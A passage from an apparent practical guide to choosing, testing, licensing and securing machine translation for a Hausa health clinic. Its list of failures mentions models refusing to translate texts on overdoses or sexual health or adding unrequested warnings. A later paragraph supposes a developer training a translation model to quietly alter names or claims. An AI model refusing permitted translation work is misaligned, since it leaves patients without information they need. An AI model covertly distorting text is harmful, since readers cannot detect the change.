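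Gemma's FLORES score rose with more data, from 9 with 1% of it (about 6,200 texts) to 16 with 10% and 22.3 with half. The second half of the data added only about a point for Gemma, but ten points for Llama.

The choice of teacher also affected quality. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 sentences in Khasi, which NLLB doesn't support. An LLM judge rated its translations from English 0 out of 1 before training, 0.17 after training with Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher, and 0.51 with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers consider 0.8 a good translation. Small models also reproduced their teachers' faults, such as NLLB's tendency to stop in the middle of a long passage.

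The teacher's translations need not cost much. If the 621,000 texts were Hausa sentences of 100 characters each, GPT-6 Luna would translate them into English for about $11. But the provider's contract may forbid using the output to train another model.

### Full fine-tuning or adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, made of two narrow tables as in low-rank factorization. The width of these tables is called the rank. At a rank of 64, the addition to a square table of 16 million parameters holds about half a million numbers.

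Adapters can be trained on cheap hardware. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that training an adapter for a 4-bit NLLB model took about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 600-million-parameter version and 6 gigabytes for the 1.3-billion-parameter version. By contrast, fully fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model nearly filled a 24-gigabyte consumer card, even with memory-saving software.

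In the Luxembourgish tests, adapters did far worse than full fine-tuning, and Song and colleagues advise against them for low-resource languages. *LLiMba* (Ballore, 2026) found the opposite for Sardinian. When translating from English, the model scored 17.3 BLEU before this stage of training, 21 after full fine-tuning, and 28.5 with a high-rank adapter.

The adapters' settings may explain much of the disagreement. The training software multiplies an adapter's effect by a scaling factor. This factor was between 0.06 and 0.25 in the Luxembourgish tests, assuming the usual formula, and 16 for the best Sardinian adapter. The Luxembourgish adapters may have learned too slowly, although the factors are not directly comparable because learning rates also matter.

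Ballore had already trained the whole model on 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian, which took 5.5 hours, so the adapter only had to build on that training. Neither study shows that one method is better in general, so a high-rank adapter is a reasonable first choice when memory is limited.

#### Does the model forget other skills?

Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities. Song and colleagues checked for this with eight English comprehension tests and called the changes minor. Gemma's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.62 when it was trained to write Luxembourgish, and to 0.59 when it was trained to translate from Luxembourgish instead. On one test, training to translate from Luxembourgish lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.25.

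That loss is noticeable but not drastic, and it matters more for a model that also has to answer questions than for one that only translates. The tests don't show whether the model still follows instructions about style or terminology, so a clinic would have to check that.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using examples. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained without examples did worse than the original model when the prompt contained a very similar translation. In the Efik tests, Gemma fine-tuned on 250 sentences did slightly worse than the untuned version with 25 to 100 examples. An organisation that wants to use both methods should test the original model with the same examples.

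### What the data costs and who owns it

The Bhili project spent 27,000 hours on 110,000 sentences, or about 15 minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 sentences take 245 hours and 50,000 take about 12,300. Assuming translators earn $10 an hour, that comes to about $2,500 and $123,000 respectively, far more than a $4 training run.

Correcting machine translations is usually faster than translating from scratch. *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 110 translators used this method to produce over 200,000 training pairs in English, Sinhala and Tamil, which still took three years. The translators worked on the test sets without machine output, which avoids favouring the system that produced the drafts. Most were paid at government-approved rates, and others chose co-authorship of the study instead.

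Even this large project produced only 1,000 English–Sinhala and 2,000 English–Tamil training pairs about health. Existing official translations can be a cheaper source of pairs. Carraro and colleagues matched the two versions of the constitution by article and paragraph number, and a clinic could similarly match numbered sections in a health ministry's bilingual guidelines.

A project that pays for translations may still need permission to use them, because the publisher may have rights in the original text and the translators may have rights in their translations. Song and colleagues could not publish the news articles they trained on. For Nheengatu, one outside source had given written permission to redistribute its text, and other permissions were still pending.

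Speakers may also want a say in how a system writes their language. Nheengatu has at least four spelling traditions, and Carraro and colleagues say the community should decide which one a system uses. They acknowledge that researchers, not the community, approved the glossary. Researchers and speakers can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing before the work starts whether others may train on the translations, who may publish or sell the resulting model, and who can correct the glossary later.

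### What to try with 50, 1,000 and 50,000 sentences

Before adapting anything, the clinic should run a few leaflets through every system that officially supports its language. One of them may already do better than a small model would after a lot of training, as NLLB did in Luxembourgish.

**With 50 translated sentences**, a team should put them all in the prompt of a strong general model and ask a speaker of the language to judge translations of new text. Adding fifty random examples raised Gemini's average score in the ten languages from 28.7 to 37.5. Translating 10,000 sentences this way with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.80 if the prompt is cached. Fifty sentences are too few for training, and holding some back for testing would not give a reliable score.

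**With 1,000 sentences**, the clinic should set aside about 200 for testing, taken from whole leaflets that share no passages with the rest. Otherwise the scores will be too high, as they were for Bodo. The other 800 can serve as a translation memory. The clinic can sensibly start with 15 retrieved examples per sentence, then try 50. ModernMT is worth trying if it supports the language. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly if the text cannot be sent outside the clinic and an open model already handles the language.

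**With 50,000 sentences**, fine-tuning a small model becomes a serious option. The clinic should:

1. Set aside about 1,000 sentences that cover every kind of text it translates.
2. Fine-tune an NLLB model, or another open model that knows the language or a close relative.
3. Repeat the training two or three times with different random starting points. Carraro and colleagues began doing this after two promising results from single runs failed to hold up.
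4. Compare the result with a general model that retrieves examples from the same sentences.
5. Add distilled data if the small model still falls short and a good teacher is available.

Hausa already has about 50,000 public sentence pairs with English, which is near this level. Few of them are likely to come from patient leaflets, so the clinic should still pay for some corrected leaflet sentences.

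## Testing the candidates and counting the cost of errors

The clinic has several candidates for its leaflets, such as a cheap general model sold by API, Google Translate and a fine-tuned NLLB model. Published scores can shorten the list, but they can't show which one translates patient leaflets into Hausa best. To find out, the clinic can have three Hausa speakers rate translations of 150 passages from its own texts, which would take them roughly 20 to 47 hours in total. For an organisation that pays people to correct translations, translation quality usually matters much more than the price of the model, because correction costs far more than machine translation.

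### What speakers of Hausa and Fongbe preferred

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested three proprietary models and one small open model on translation from English. For each language, three speakers rated the proprietary models' translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each one. The table shows the overall ratings next to chrF++ scores from a separate test of 2,500 sentences.

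| Model | Hausa, speakers | Hausa, chrF++ | Fongbe, speakers | Fongbe, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 38.4 | 1.05 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 40.4 | 1.03 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 38.5 | 2.20 | 18.6 |

Gemini came first in Fongbe, where the speakers picked it as the best system 99% of the time, but its translations still needed a complete rewrite before they could be used. It came last in Hausa, where the speakers picked it 13% of the time.

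Automatic scores would have misled the clinic about the Hausa translations. All five metrics in the study ranked Claude first, but the speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini were level on chrF++, although the speakers rated them more than a point apart. Gemini's Hausa scored 3.54 for fluency but only 3.02 for preserving the meaning, so someone who read the Hausa without the English could easily overrate it.

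The study is small and its models are old. GPT-4o Mini's lead over Claude could be partly due to chance, but the gaps between Gemini and the others are probably too large for that. The open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so badly on the automatic metrics that the speakers did not rate it. The ratings therefore don't show how newer open models or a fine-tuned NLLB would compare.

Poor reference translations are one reason to distrust the automatic scores. When Adjovi and colleagues checked a sample of the references, they found problems mainly in Fongbe. One supposed Fongbe sentence was Chinese in Latin letters, and another was garbled. A correct translation will score low when a metric compares it with such a reference.

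### Which automatic scores to trust

Adjovi and colleagues recommend chrF++ as the main automatic metric because it doesn't depend on a neural network that knows the language. Their results support this only weakly. In the Hausa test above, the speakers' favourite had the lowest chrF++ score of the three proprietary models, though by a tiny margin. All three scored well above Qwen2.5-7B, which got 20.7. The clinic can therefore use chrF++ to drop obviously bad candidates.

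Trained metrics can fail in a language that their underlying network never learned. COMET gave its highest Fongbe score to Qwen2.5-7B, which came last on BLEU and chrF++. BERTScore compares a network's numerical representations of the words in two texts. It was of little use in either language because even unrelated texts had an average similarity above 0.99 out of 1.

Metrics are also less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, had the same annotators mark errors by the same six systems in news and in two technical fields. On chemical texts, the agreement score was 0.96 between people but only 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics. Metrics may be similarly unreliable on patient leaflets, since developers build most of them on WMT's test texts.

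#### Damage from quantization

Some common metrics also miss the effects of compressing a model. Gowda's *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* compared Gemma 3 12B with compressed versions on 1,121 passages from WMT25. It drew 4,000 random samples from the results and counted how often the original scored better than each compressed version.

| Metric | Original scored better than a 4-bit version | Passages needed to detect the difference |
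|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, with references | 100% of samples | 172 |
| chrF, averaged over passages | 100% | 258 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 98% | 989 |
| COMET-22 | 59% | about 85,000 |
| XCOMET-XL | 35% | Favoured the 4-bit version |

Storage at 4 bits caused a small loss that a team using only COMET-22 would probably miss. MetricX rose from 5.49 to 5.72 on its 25-point error scale. Readers might not notice the difference, but nobody rated the translations to find out. At 8 bits, the metrics showed no consistent loss. A clinic considering a 4-bit model should test that exact version, since ratings of the full model may not apply to it.

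#### Language models as judges

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks, language models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. But it also found that agreement varied a lot between languages and subjects, and was sometimes low for both people and models.

LLM judges also have known biases. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists several, including favoring a translation because of its position in the prompt, or because the judge itself or a related model produced it. The clinic should therefore choose a judge from a developer with no candidate in the test, and vary the order of the translations.

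Small open models can evaluate translations. Those that Guttmann and colleagues tested can score a translation, mark its errors and write a corrected version in response to a single prompt. Similarly, the title of the WMT26 evaluation task's findings, which Machine Translate lists in the conference programme, calls small open models "competitive quality evaluators".

The clinic would still have to check the judge in Hausa. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends having people rate at least a small part of the data and, if reference translations exist, using chrF alongside the judge to catch output in the wrong variety of a language. Once speakers have rated 150 passages, the clinic can run the judge on the same translations. If the judge ranks the candidates in the same order as the speakers did and finds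 most of the serious errors, it can help screen new versions of a model.

### A test with 150 passages

The procedure below adapts a rating method that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, developed for comparing several translations side by side.

1. Choose about 150 passages of roughly 400 characters from at least 30 leaflets. Include dosage instructions and warnings, and leave out any text that is in the translation memory or the training data.
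2. Translate them with three candidates, using the settings and instructions planned for real work. If a candidate will normally translate whole leaflets, give it whole leaflets and take the passages from the results.
3. Remove the systems' names and shuffle the order of the translations for each leaflet.
4. Ask three people who read both languages well to work separately. They mark each error as minor or major and then score every translation from 0 to 100. An error is major if it changes or confuses the meaning.
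5. Compare the average scores and the number of passages with a major error, and look at the results only when everyone has finished.

Zouhar and colleagues match the scores to the work a translation still needs. Translations that score 85 or more need little or no proofreading, those from 65 to 80 need light proofreading, and those from 45 to 60 need substantial revision. Scores from 25 to 40 call for a major rewrite, and at 20 or below the source text has to be translated again.

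The researchers tested the method with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Showing three translations together cut the average time per translated passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17. Showing a fourth translation brought no further benefit.

A spreadsheet is enough for a test this small, but free software makes it easier. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a tool in which five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a trial. The tool displays the translations side by side, can include deliberately bad ones to check that raters are paying attention, and shows which differences are statistically significant. Even researchers often skip human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 translation papers from 2025 conferences, and 55 reported none.

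#### What the test costs

Each speaker rates 450 translations, three for each of 150 passages. At 53.7 seconds each, that takes 6.7 hours. Ten bilingual first-time users of Pearmut took 124 seconds per translation, and at that pace the work would take 15.5 hours. Three speakers therefore need about 20 to 47 hours in total, or $200 to $470 at the $10 an hour assumed earlier. With 100 passages the range is 13 to 31 hours, and with 200 it is 27 to 62. Someone also has to choose the passages and prepare the files. The translations cost about $1.20 with Google's standard service.

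A clinic with a single Hausa-speaking nurse could start with 50 passages, which would take two to five hours. Fifty passages are enough to reject a system as bad as the ones in the Fongbe test, but not to tell which of two good systems is better.

#### Failures to look for

An average score can hide a few dangerous mistakes, so the raters should know what to look for:

- **Wrong language.** The output may be in a related language or the wrong variety, as when Gemini wrote something like Hindi instead of Bodo. Raters should give such a passage zero.
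- **Omission.** A missing sentence is easy to overlook in fluent text, and a software setting can cause it. Gowda and colleagues describe a WMT26 entry that stopped after 150 tokens and so cut off longer paragraphs. With a token premium of 2.15, that limit would cover only about 280 characters of English source when translating into Hausa.
- **Invented text.** Anything that the source does not support is a major error, even if it sounds like sensible medical advice.
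- **Wrong numbers or doses.** A simple program can check that every figure in the English also appears in the Hausa. It will miss mistakes in phrases such as "twice a day" or "half a tablet", so a person has to check those.
- **Refusal.** A model may decline to translate a text about overdoses or sexual health, or add a warning of its own. The WMT26 programme includes a set of test texts by Lisa Vasileva for refusals and invented text.
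- **Wrong register.** The translation may sound rude, stiff or too technical for a patient. It helps to have at least one rater who resembles the intended reader.

#### How certain the result is

To compare two systems, the clinic averages the three speakers' scores for each translation and subtracts one system's score from the other's, passage by passage. The likely range for the true difference is then:

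95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of passages)

Suppose one system leads by 5 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. With 150 passages the margin of error is 3.2 points, so the true lead is probably between 1.8 and 8.2. The margin would be 3.9 points with 100 passages and 2.8 with 200. A lead of only 2 points would be too small to rely on, and the clinic could reasonably choose the cheaper system.

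The true margin is somewhat wider, because passages from the same leaflet often contain the same mistakes. The bootstrap method can allow for this. A program draws leaflets at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as in the test. It then calculates the average difference. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range.

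Adjovi and colleagues recommend using at least 2,500 sentences to rank systems by automatic scores. This advice rests partly on a 1,000-sentence test in which Claude's BLEU score for Hausa was 2.84, compared with 14.91 on 10,000 sentences. A gap that large looks more like a failed run than sampling error. When speakers judged the translations instead, 50 sentences were enough to show that Gemini was far ahead in Fongbe.

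Rare errors are harder to measure. If a system makes no serious errors in 150 passages, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 2% (roughly 3 divided by the number of passages). The clinic's 200 leaflets contain about 2,500 passages of this length, so as many as 50 could have a serious error. A clean test result therefore doesn't justify publishing dosage instructions unchecked.

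### Adding revision to the price

Post-editing is usually the largest expense. A simple estimate of the whole cost is:

total cost = machine cost + words × share of words revised × price of revision per word

The test estimates the share of words in passages that score below 85 or contain a major error. This share can vary widely. For the translation platform AIDA Agents, 70% to 98% of passages in an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without revision, leaving 2% to 30% to revise, according to a report in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*.

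The next table assumes a million words of English, or about 6 million characters, and a price of $0.04 for each revised word. That price is a round number, so an organisation should replace it with a quote from its own translators. The language-model prices include the Hausa token premium and assume thinking mode is off.

| System | Machine cost | Total, 20% revised | Total, 30% revised |
|---|---|---|---|
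| GPT-6 Luna | $2 | $8,002 | $12,002 |
| Google Cloud Translation | $120 | $8,120 | $12,120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $141 | $8,141 | $12,141 |
| Open model on an H100, rented for a month | $2,124 | $10,124 | $14,124 |

Revising 30% of the words instead of 20% adds $4,000, over 30 times what Google charges for the translation. A more expensive system breaks even when it reduces the share of words revised by its extra cost divided by the cost of revising every word, here $40,000. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $139 more than GPT-6 Luna, so it only has to reduce that share by about 0.35 percentage points. If revision costs $0.02 a word, the required reduction is still only 0.7 points.

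The same calculation applies to open models. To justify its cost, the rented H100 has to save about 5 percentage points compared with GPT-6 Luna. Spending $2,500 on 1,000 translated sentences to adapt a model has to save about 6 points if the model then translates a million words, and less if it translates more. Savings of this size are plausible for a language that general models handle badly, but only a test can confirm them.

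The formula leaves out the cost of finding the errors. Someone has to read every translation next to its source to know which words need revision. At an assumed $0.01 a word, that adds $10,000 per million words to the budget for every system, so it doesn't change which one is cheapest. An LLM judge could flag the most suspicious passages to read first, though it would miss some errors.

#### When a better model does not save money

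A better model saves nothing on revision if the translator charges a flat rate per word, at least until the client and translator agree on a new rate. It also saves little if its drafts are still so poor that the translator has to start again. For Fongbe, raising the rating from 1.05 to 2.20 would probably not reduce the bill.

The savings also disappear when nobody revises the text. An organisation that publishes a billion characters a month in Hausa without revision would pay about $290 with GPT-6 Luna and $5,880 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol's better translations would benefit readers, but the organisation would not recover the extra $5,590 through lower revision costs. It has to decide what fewer errors are worth to its readers, and whether the text is safe to publish unrevised.

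A cheap model may be good enough for staff who only want the gist of an incoming letter and can ask the sender if something is unclear. A patient who reads a wrong dose in a leaflet may be unable to tell that it is wrong. The clinic should therefore pay a Hausa speaker to check every leaflet, whichever model it chooses. At $0.01 a word, checking all 200 would cost about $1,700.

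## Licences, confidentiality and continued access

Hy-MT2 has the most permissive licence of the main open translation models, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. NLLB-200 and North Small Translate are free only for non-commercial use, which excludes most companies. The clinic can use almost any API to translate a leaflet it is about to publish, but for patients' letters it needs a suitable contract with the provider or a model it runs itself. A downloaded model also keeps working if a provider withdraws its service, though someone has to maintain it.

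### What the licences allow

| Model | Licence | Charity | Ministry | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Non-commercial use | Non-commercial use | No commercial use |
| TranslateGemma | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes, within Google's use policy | Yes, within Google's use policy | Yes, within Google's use policy |
| Hy-MT2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hy-MT3 | Not named in *Hy-MT3* | Check the licence file | Check the licence file | Check the licence file |
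| PLaMo 3 Translate | PLaMo Community License | Free up to 1 billion yen of yearly income | Should ask the developer | Free up to the same limit, then paid |
| North Small Translate | Research and non-commercial use | Non-commercial use | Non-commercial use | Needs a paid licence |

The Creative Commons licence for NLLB-200 restricts the purposes for which the model can be used. A charity that sells translations to raise money could break it, and it is unclear whether a private clinic may use the model to translate free leaflets for its paying patients. The same restriction applies to fine-tuned versions, even if a company trains the model on its own sentences. This includes any version fine-tuned for Hausa, which is otherwise one of the clinic's best options for offline use. Meta also describes NLLB-200 as a research model and advises against using it for medical or legal text, but this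 advice concerns quality and is not a condition of the licence.

People have to accept Google's licence before they can download TranslateGemma, according to Google's *translategemma-27b-it*. The April 2026 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* contains no ban on commercial use and no revenue limit, and Google claims no rights in the translations. But a few of the conditions might surprise a small organisation:

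- Offering the model to others through a website counts as distribution. A charity with a public translation page therefore has to write Google's use restrictions into its own terms and tell its users about them.
- Google may restrict the use of the model, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the rules.
- If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user has to delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions.

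Google reserves the right to change its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), so new rules could apply to a copy downloaded years ago. Google also bans using the model to practise medicine without a licence. Translating an approved leaflet is unlikely to count, but an app that used the model to advise patients might.

Tencent's licences have become much less restrictive. In September 2025, Tencent excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence for one of its image models (Tencent, 2025). It also initially released Hy-MT2 under its own licence. *You open-sourced my ass*, a complaint on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, quotes some of that licence's terms. Under those terms, services with more than 100 million monthly users needed Tencent's permission, nobody could use the model to improve other AI models, and disputes had to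 go to a court in Hong Kong.

Tencent then moved Hy-MT2 to Apache 2.0, as Tencent Hunyuan's *Open-source upgrade unlocked* announced. Apache 2.0 applies worldwide, so no regional exclusion remains, and Tencent cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and mark any files they changed. Early downloads and versions that others converted for phones may still include the old licence file.

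In *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, a European user, ilintar, thanked Tencent for lifting the EU restriction on its general model Hy3. That is encouraging, but the change does not automatically cover Hy-MT3. *Hy-MT3* does not name a licence, so a European buyer should still read the licence file that comes with the model.

PLaMo 3 Translate is free for commercial and non-commercial use if the user's income or sales in the last financial year were no more than 1 billion yen (roughly $6.5 million), according to PLaMo翻訳. Grants and donations probably count as income, so many international charities would be over the limit. The announcement mentions only companies and individuals, so a ministry should ask the developer, Preferred Networks, whether it qualifies.

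A ministry that offers free public information could probably use North Small Translate without paying, but it should get Cohere's agreement in writing if it charges for the service. A company that doesn't want to pay could use Command A+ instead.

### Training on another system's translations

Anyone who trains a small model on a stronger model's translations must also follow the stronger model's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for building competitors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). Google prohibits using its AI output to develop other machine-learning models, according to a July 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

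It is unclear whether a small English–Hausa model for one clinic competes with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI would have little reason to object if the clinic used the model only internally, and more reason to object if the clinic published or sold it. The safest course is to ask OpenAI in writing.

An organisation can run into these limits without intending to distil a model. Suppose a nurse corrects Google's translations for two years and the clinic saves the results in its translation memory. If the clinic then fine-tunes NLLB on that memory, it is training a model partly on Google's output. Recording which system produced each draft translation would let the clinic exclude those sentences from the training data.

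Some open models also put conditions on training other models with their output. Under the Gemma terms, a model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly counts as a derivative. The terms allow this, but Google's use restrictions then apply to the new model. Hy-MT2 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition, so it is legally the simplest teacher for the languages it supports, which do not include Hausa.

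### What happens to text sent to an API

Free services carry the most risk. In 2017, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found dismissal letters, contracts and other private documents in Google's search results after people had pasted them into the free site Translate.com. On the free tier of the Gemini API, human reviewers may read and annotate the source text and the translation, according to a 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. Google first separates the text from the customer's account, but a patient's name in a letter can still identify the patient. Google tells users not to submit confidential or personal information to the free service.

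Paying customers usually get better confidentiality terms. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on API text by default and normally deleted it within 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Microsoft did not store text sent to Translator for translation. DeepL deleted its paying customers' text after translating it, but could train on text from its free translator. These terms change, so the clinic should keep a copy of the version it accepts.

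A court can override a provider's promise to delete text. In May 2025, the US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new data until late September and covered API customers, except those with an agreement that OpenAI would not store their data.

Paying for processing in a particular region can satisfy a rule about where data may go. But US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad, even in a European data centre.

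#### Health and asylum records

Most data protection laws treat health information as especially sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to have a contract with any company that processes personal data for it, and limits transfers of that data outside the EU. In the United States, a hospital covered by the health privacy law HIPAA needs a "business associate agreement" before it sends patient records to a translation provider. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023, which would apply to the clinic, also regulates data processors, health data and transfers abroad.

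Asylum records need even more care, because a leak can endanger the applicant or relatives at home. EU law forbids asylum authorities from revealing information about a claim to the people the applicant fears. Replacing names with placeholders before translation helps, but a village, a date and a description of an arrest may be enough to identify someone.

An organisation that wants to send such records to an API should first get answers to these questions in writing:

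- Will the provider train on the text, and when may its staff read it?
- How long do the provider and its subcontractors keep the text, including in logs and backups?
- In which countries do they process and store it?
- How quickly will the provider report a breach?
- Does the contract allow the planned use?

In March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* banned use of the API in clinical practice. A clinic should check whether the version it accepts still includes this ban.

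Choosing an open model does not settle these questions if someone else hosts it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum about using Gemma through its API. The reply was that the API terms apply because Dawid_M had not downloaded the model.

### What running a model locally solves

If the clinic translates on its own computer, no outside company receives the text, so the clinic need not worry about a provider training on it, storing it or receiving a court order about it. Renting a GPU gives only part of this protection because the text still passes through another company's machine. The clinic will usually need a data-processing contract with that company.

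The clinic also takes over the work that a provider would have done. It has to control who can use the computer, encrypt its disk, install updates, and find and delete every copy of a patient's text. Translation software may log each request, and more copies can end up in the translation memory, in backups and on phones.

A model fine-tuned on patients' letters can memorise parts of them and later reproduce them. Deleting a letter from the training files does not remove it from the model, so the clinic should take out personal details before training.

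Code supplied with a downloaded model can be a risk. Tencent's loading instructions for Hy-MT2 turn on *trust_remote_code*, a setting that allows such Python code to run on the user's computer. Hugging Face's shorter example for the same model leaves the setting off. The model's parameters are stored in the safetensors format, which holds numbers and cannot run code. It is therefore safer to try the shorter example first, on a computer without an internet connection.

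Local translation is not always more private. A provider with a good contract and a security team may protect patients' letters better than a clinic that translates them on an unencrypted laptop, which could be stolen.

### When a model is retired or withdrawn

Providers often withdraw proprietary models within a year or two. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 through its API for less than five months in 2025. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won most language pairs at WMT24, in October 2025, 16 months after its release. The replacement is usually better and often cheaper, but it can be worse in Hausa even if it is better on average, so the clinic would have to repeat its test.

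Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A clinic translating leaflets with a cheap model would probably have been unaffected, but an asylum office that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have needed a replacement for 19 days, with little time to test it.

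A downloaded model keeps working through such events, and its translations don't change from one month to the next. But it has no information from after its training data was collected. The World Health Organization introduced the name "mpox" for monkeypox in November 2022, four months after NLLB-200 came out, so the model could not have learned it. Anyone using NLLB for a leaflet about mpox would have to correct the name afterwards or fine-tune the model on new examples.

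The software used to run a model changes too. Hugging Face warns on the Hy-MT2 page that version 5 of Transformers, a library many people use to run open models, no longer supports the ready-made translation function that worked in version 4. Tencent's instructions for Hy-MT2 require version 5.6 or later. A clinic with an old translation script would therefore have to rewrite it or keep two versions of the library.

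Anyone who relies on an open model should save the parameters, the licence file and a working copy of the software together. Customers of a hosted open model can move to another host, if one exists, or download the model. Users of a proprietary model cannot take these steps, but they can keep their translation memory, glossary and test passages in ordinary files, and test a second system once a year so that they have an alternative.

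### Restrictions on Chinese models

Several of the strongest open models for translation come from China, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Hy-MT3. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The ban is only a recommendation, but an organisation working under a US federal contract should have an alternative model ready.

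Even a model that only translates and runs offline could do harm, because its developer could train it to alter certain names or claims, or it could pick up official wording from its training text. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Those tests did not measure translation. A reader who doesn't know the source language would have no way to notice that a translation had softened an accusation. Users of these models also depend on Chinese companies for new versions.

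On the other hand, a translation model doesn't need passwords, an internet connection or the ability to act on other systems, so its operator can isolate it completely. A distorted translation is also easier to catch than a distorted answer to a question, because the source text is always available for comparison. The worry that text will end up in China applies to Chinese companies' own APIs, not to a copy of the model on the user's own server.

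The remaining risk is small for patient leaflets that a speaker checks, but political text is a harder case. On Tencent's test of translation between Mandarin and five other languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B scored 83.9 and Gemma 4 31B scored 50.7, both without thinking mode. An asylum office that has to work offline might want Hy-MT3 for Uyghur applicants. Their statements may accuse the Chinese government of persecution, so the office should first have a Uyghur speaker check how the model translates them. An office that can use an API under a suitable contract could consider GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 92.1 on the same test in thinking mode.

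A ban could also affect models from companies outside China. Tether, for example, built its African-language models on small models from Alibaba. A health programme under a US federal contract would have to find out whether the ban covers such derivatives before putting them on its workers' phones.

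## How public-interest organisations have deployed translation

Wikipedia's translators can get free drafts from either Google Translate or open-weight models, so price can't explain why they used Google for four out of five published translations in late 2023. Public bodies and charities have mostly chosen a system because it covered their languages, kept text private or was donated. Whether it stayed in use has often depended on the people who speak those languages.

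### What Wikipedia's translators use

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool shows an article beside a machine-made draft in another language, which the translator corrects and publishes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site's servers, hosts MinT (Machine in Translation), which produces such drafts. Wikimedia Foundation's *Content translation/Machine Translation/MinT* lists the models behind it: NLLB-200, the OPUS models, IndicTrans2 for Indian languages and Softcatalà's models for Catalan. The Foundation has since added Google's open MADLAD-400, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *MinT machine translation system*. Its engineers optimised the models to run on ordinary processors, so MinT doesn't need GPUs.

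Language coverage was an important reason to host open models. The Wikimedia Foundation planned a public MinT website that would serve 50 languages that commercial services such as Google Translate did not support.

The table shows where the drafts of published translations came from. It leaves out two small services.

| Source of the draft | August–October 2022 | August–October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
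| Google Translate | 69,824 (82.7%) | 63,335 (80.3%) |
| NLLB-200, OPUS and MinT | 5,767 (6.8%) | 6,300 (8.0%) |
| Yandex | 2,965 (3.5%) | 1,505 (1.9%) |
| Apertium, an open rule-based system | 1,576 (1.9%) | 2,144 (2.7%) |
| None, translated from scratch | 3,270 (3.9%) | 4,704 (6.0%) |

The two main machine translation options for Wikipedia's translators both depended at first on companies providing them free. Google began offering its service in 2019. Meta ran NLLB-200 for the translators on its own servers in 2022, and the Wikimedia Foundation was able to move the model to its own machines the following year because Meta had published the parameters. If Google stopped providing its service free, the Foundation would have to pay for it or move translators to another option.

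Translators can switch services, and some have clear preferences. MinT was the default from English into isiZulu, but translators used Google for 55 of 57 translations. From English into Sesotho, Google was the default, but they chose MinT for 9 of 15. The numbers are small and the records don't include the translators' reasons, but these results suggest that an organisation should let translators choose a system for each language pair instead of picking one for everything.

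The coverage argument for open models has also weakened since then. Google supported about 100 languages in Wikipedia's tool in 2023. By May 2026, Google Translate as a whole supported more than 247 and DeepL 109, according to Machine Translate's *May 2026 newsletter* (2026). The newsletter also lists Omnilingual MT, Meta's system for 1,600 languages, as a free, open-source release, but in March Meta had published only the system's test collections. If the models are now available under a suitable licence, MinT could regain some of its lead in coverage.

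### Systems built for privacy or public use

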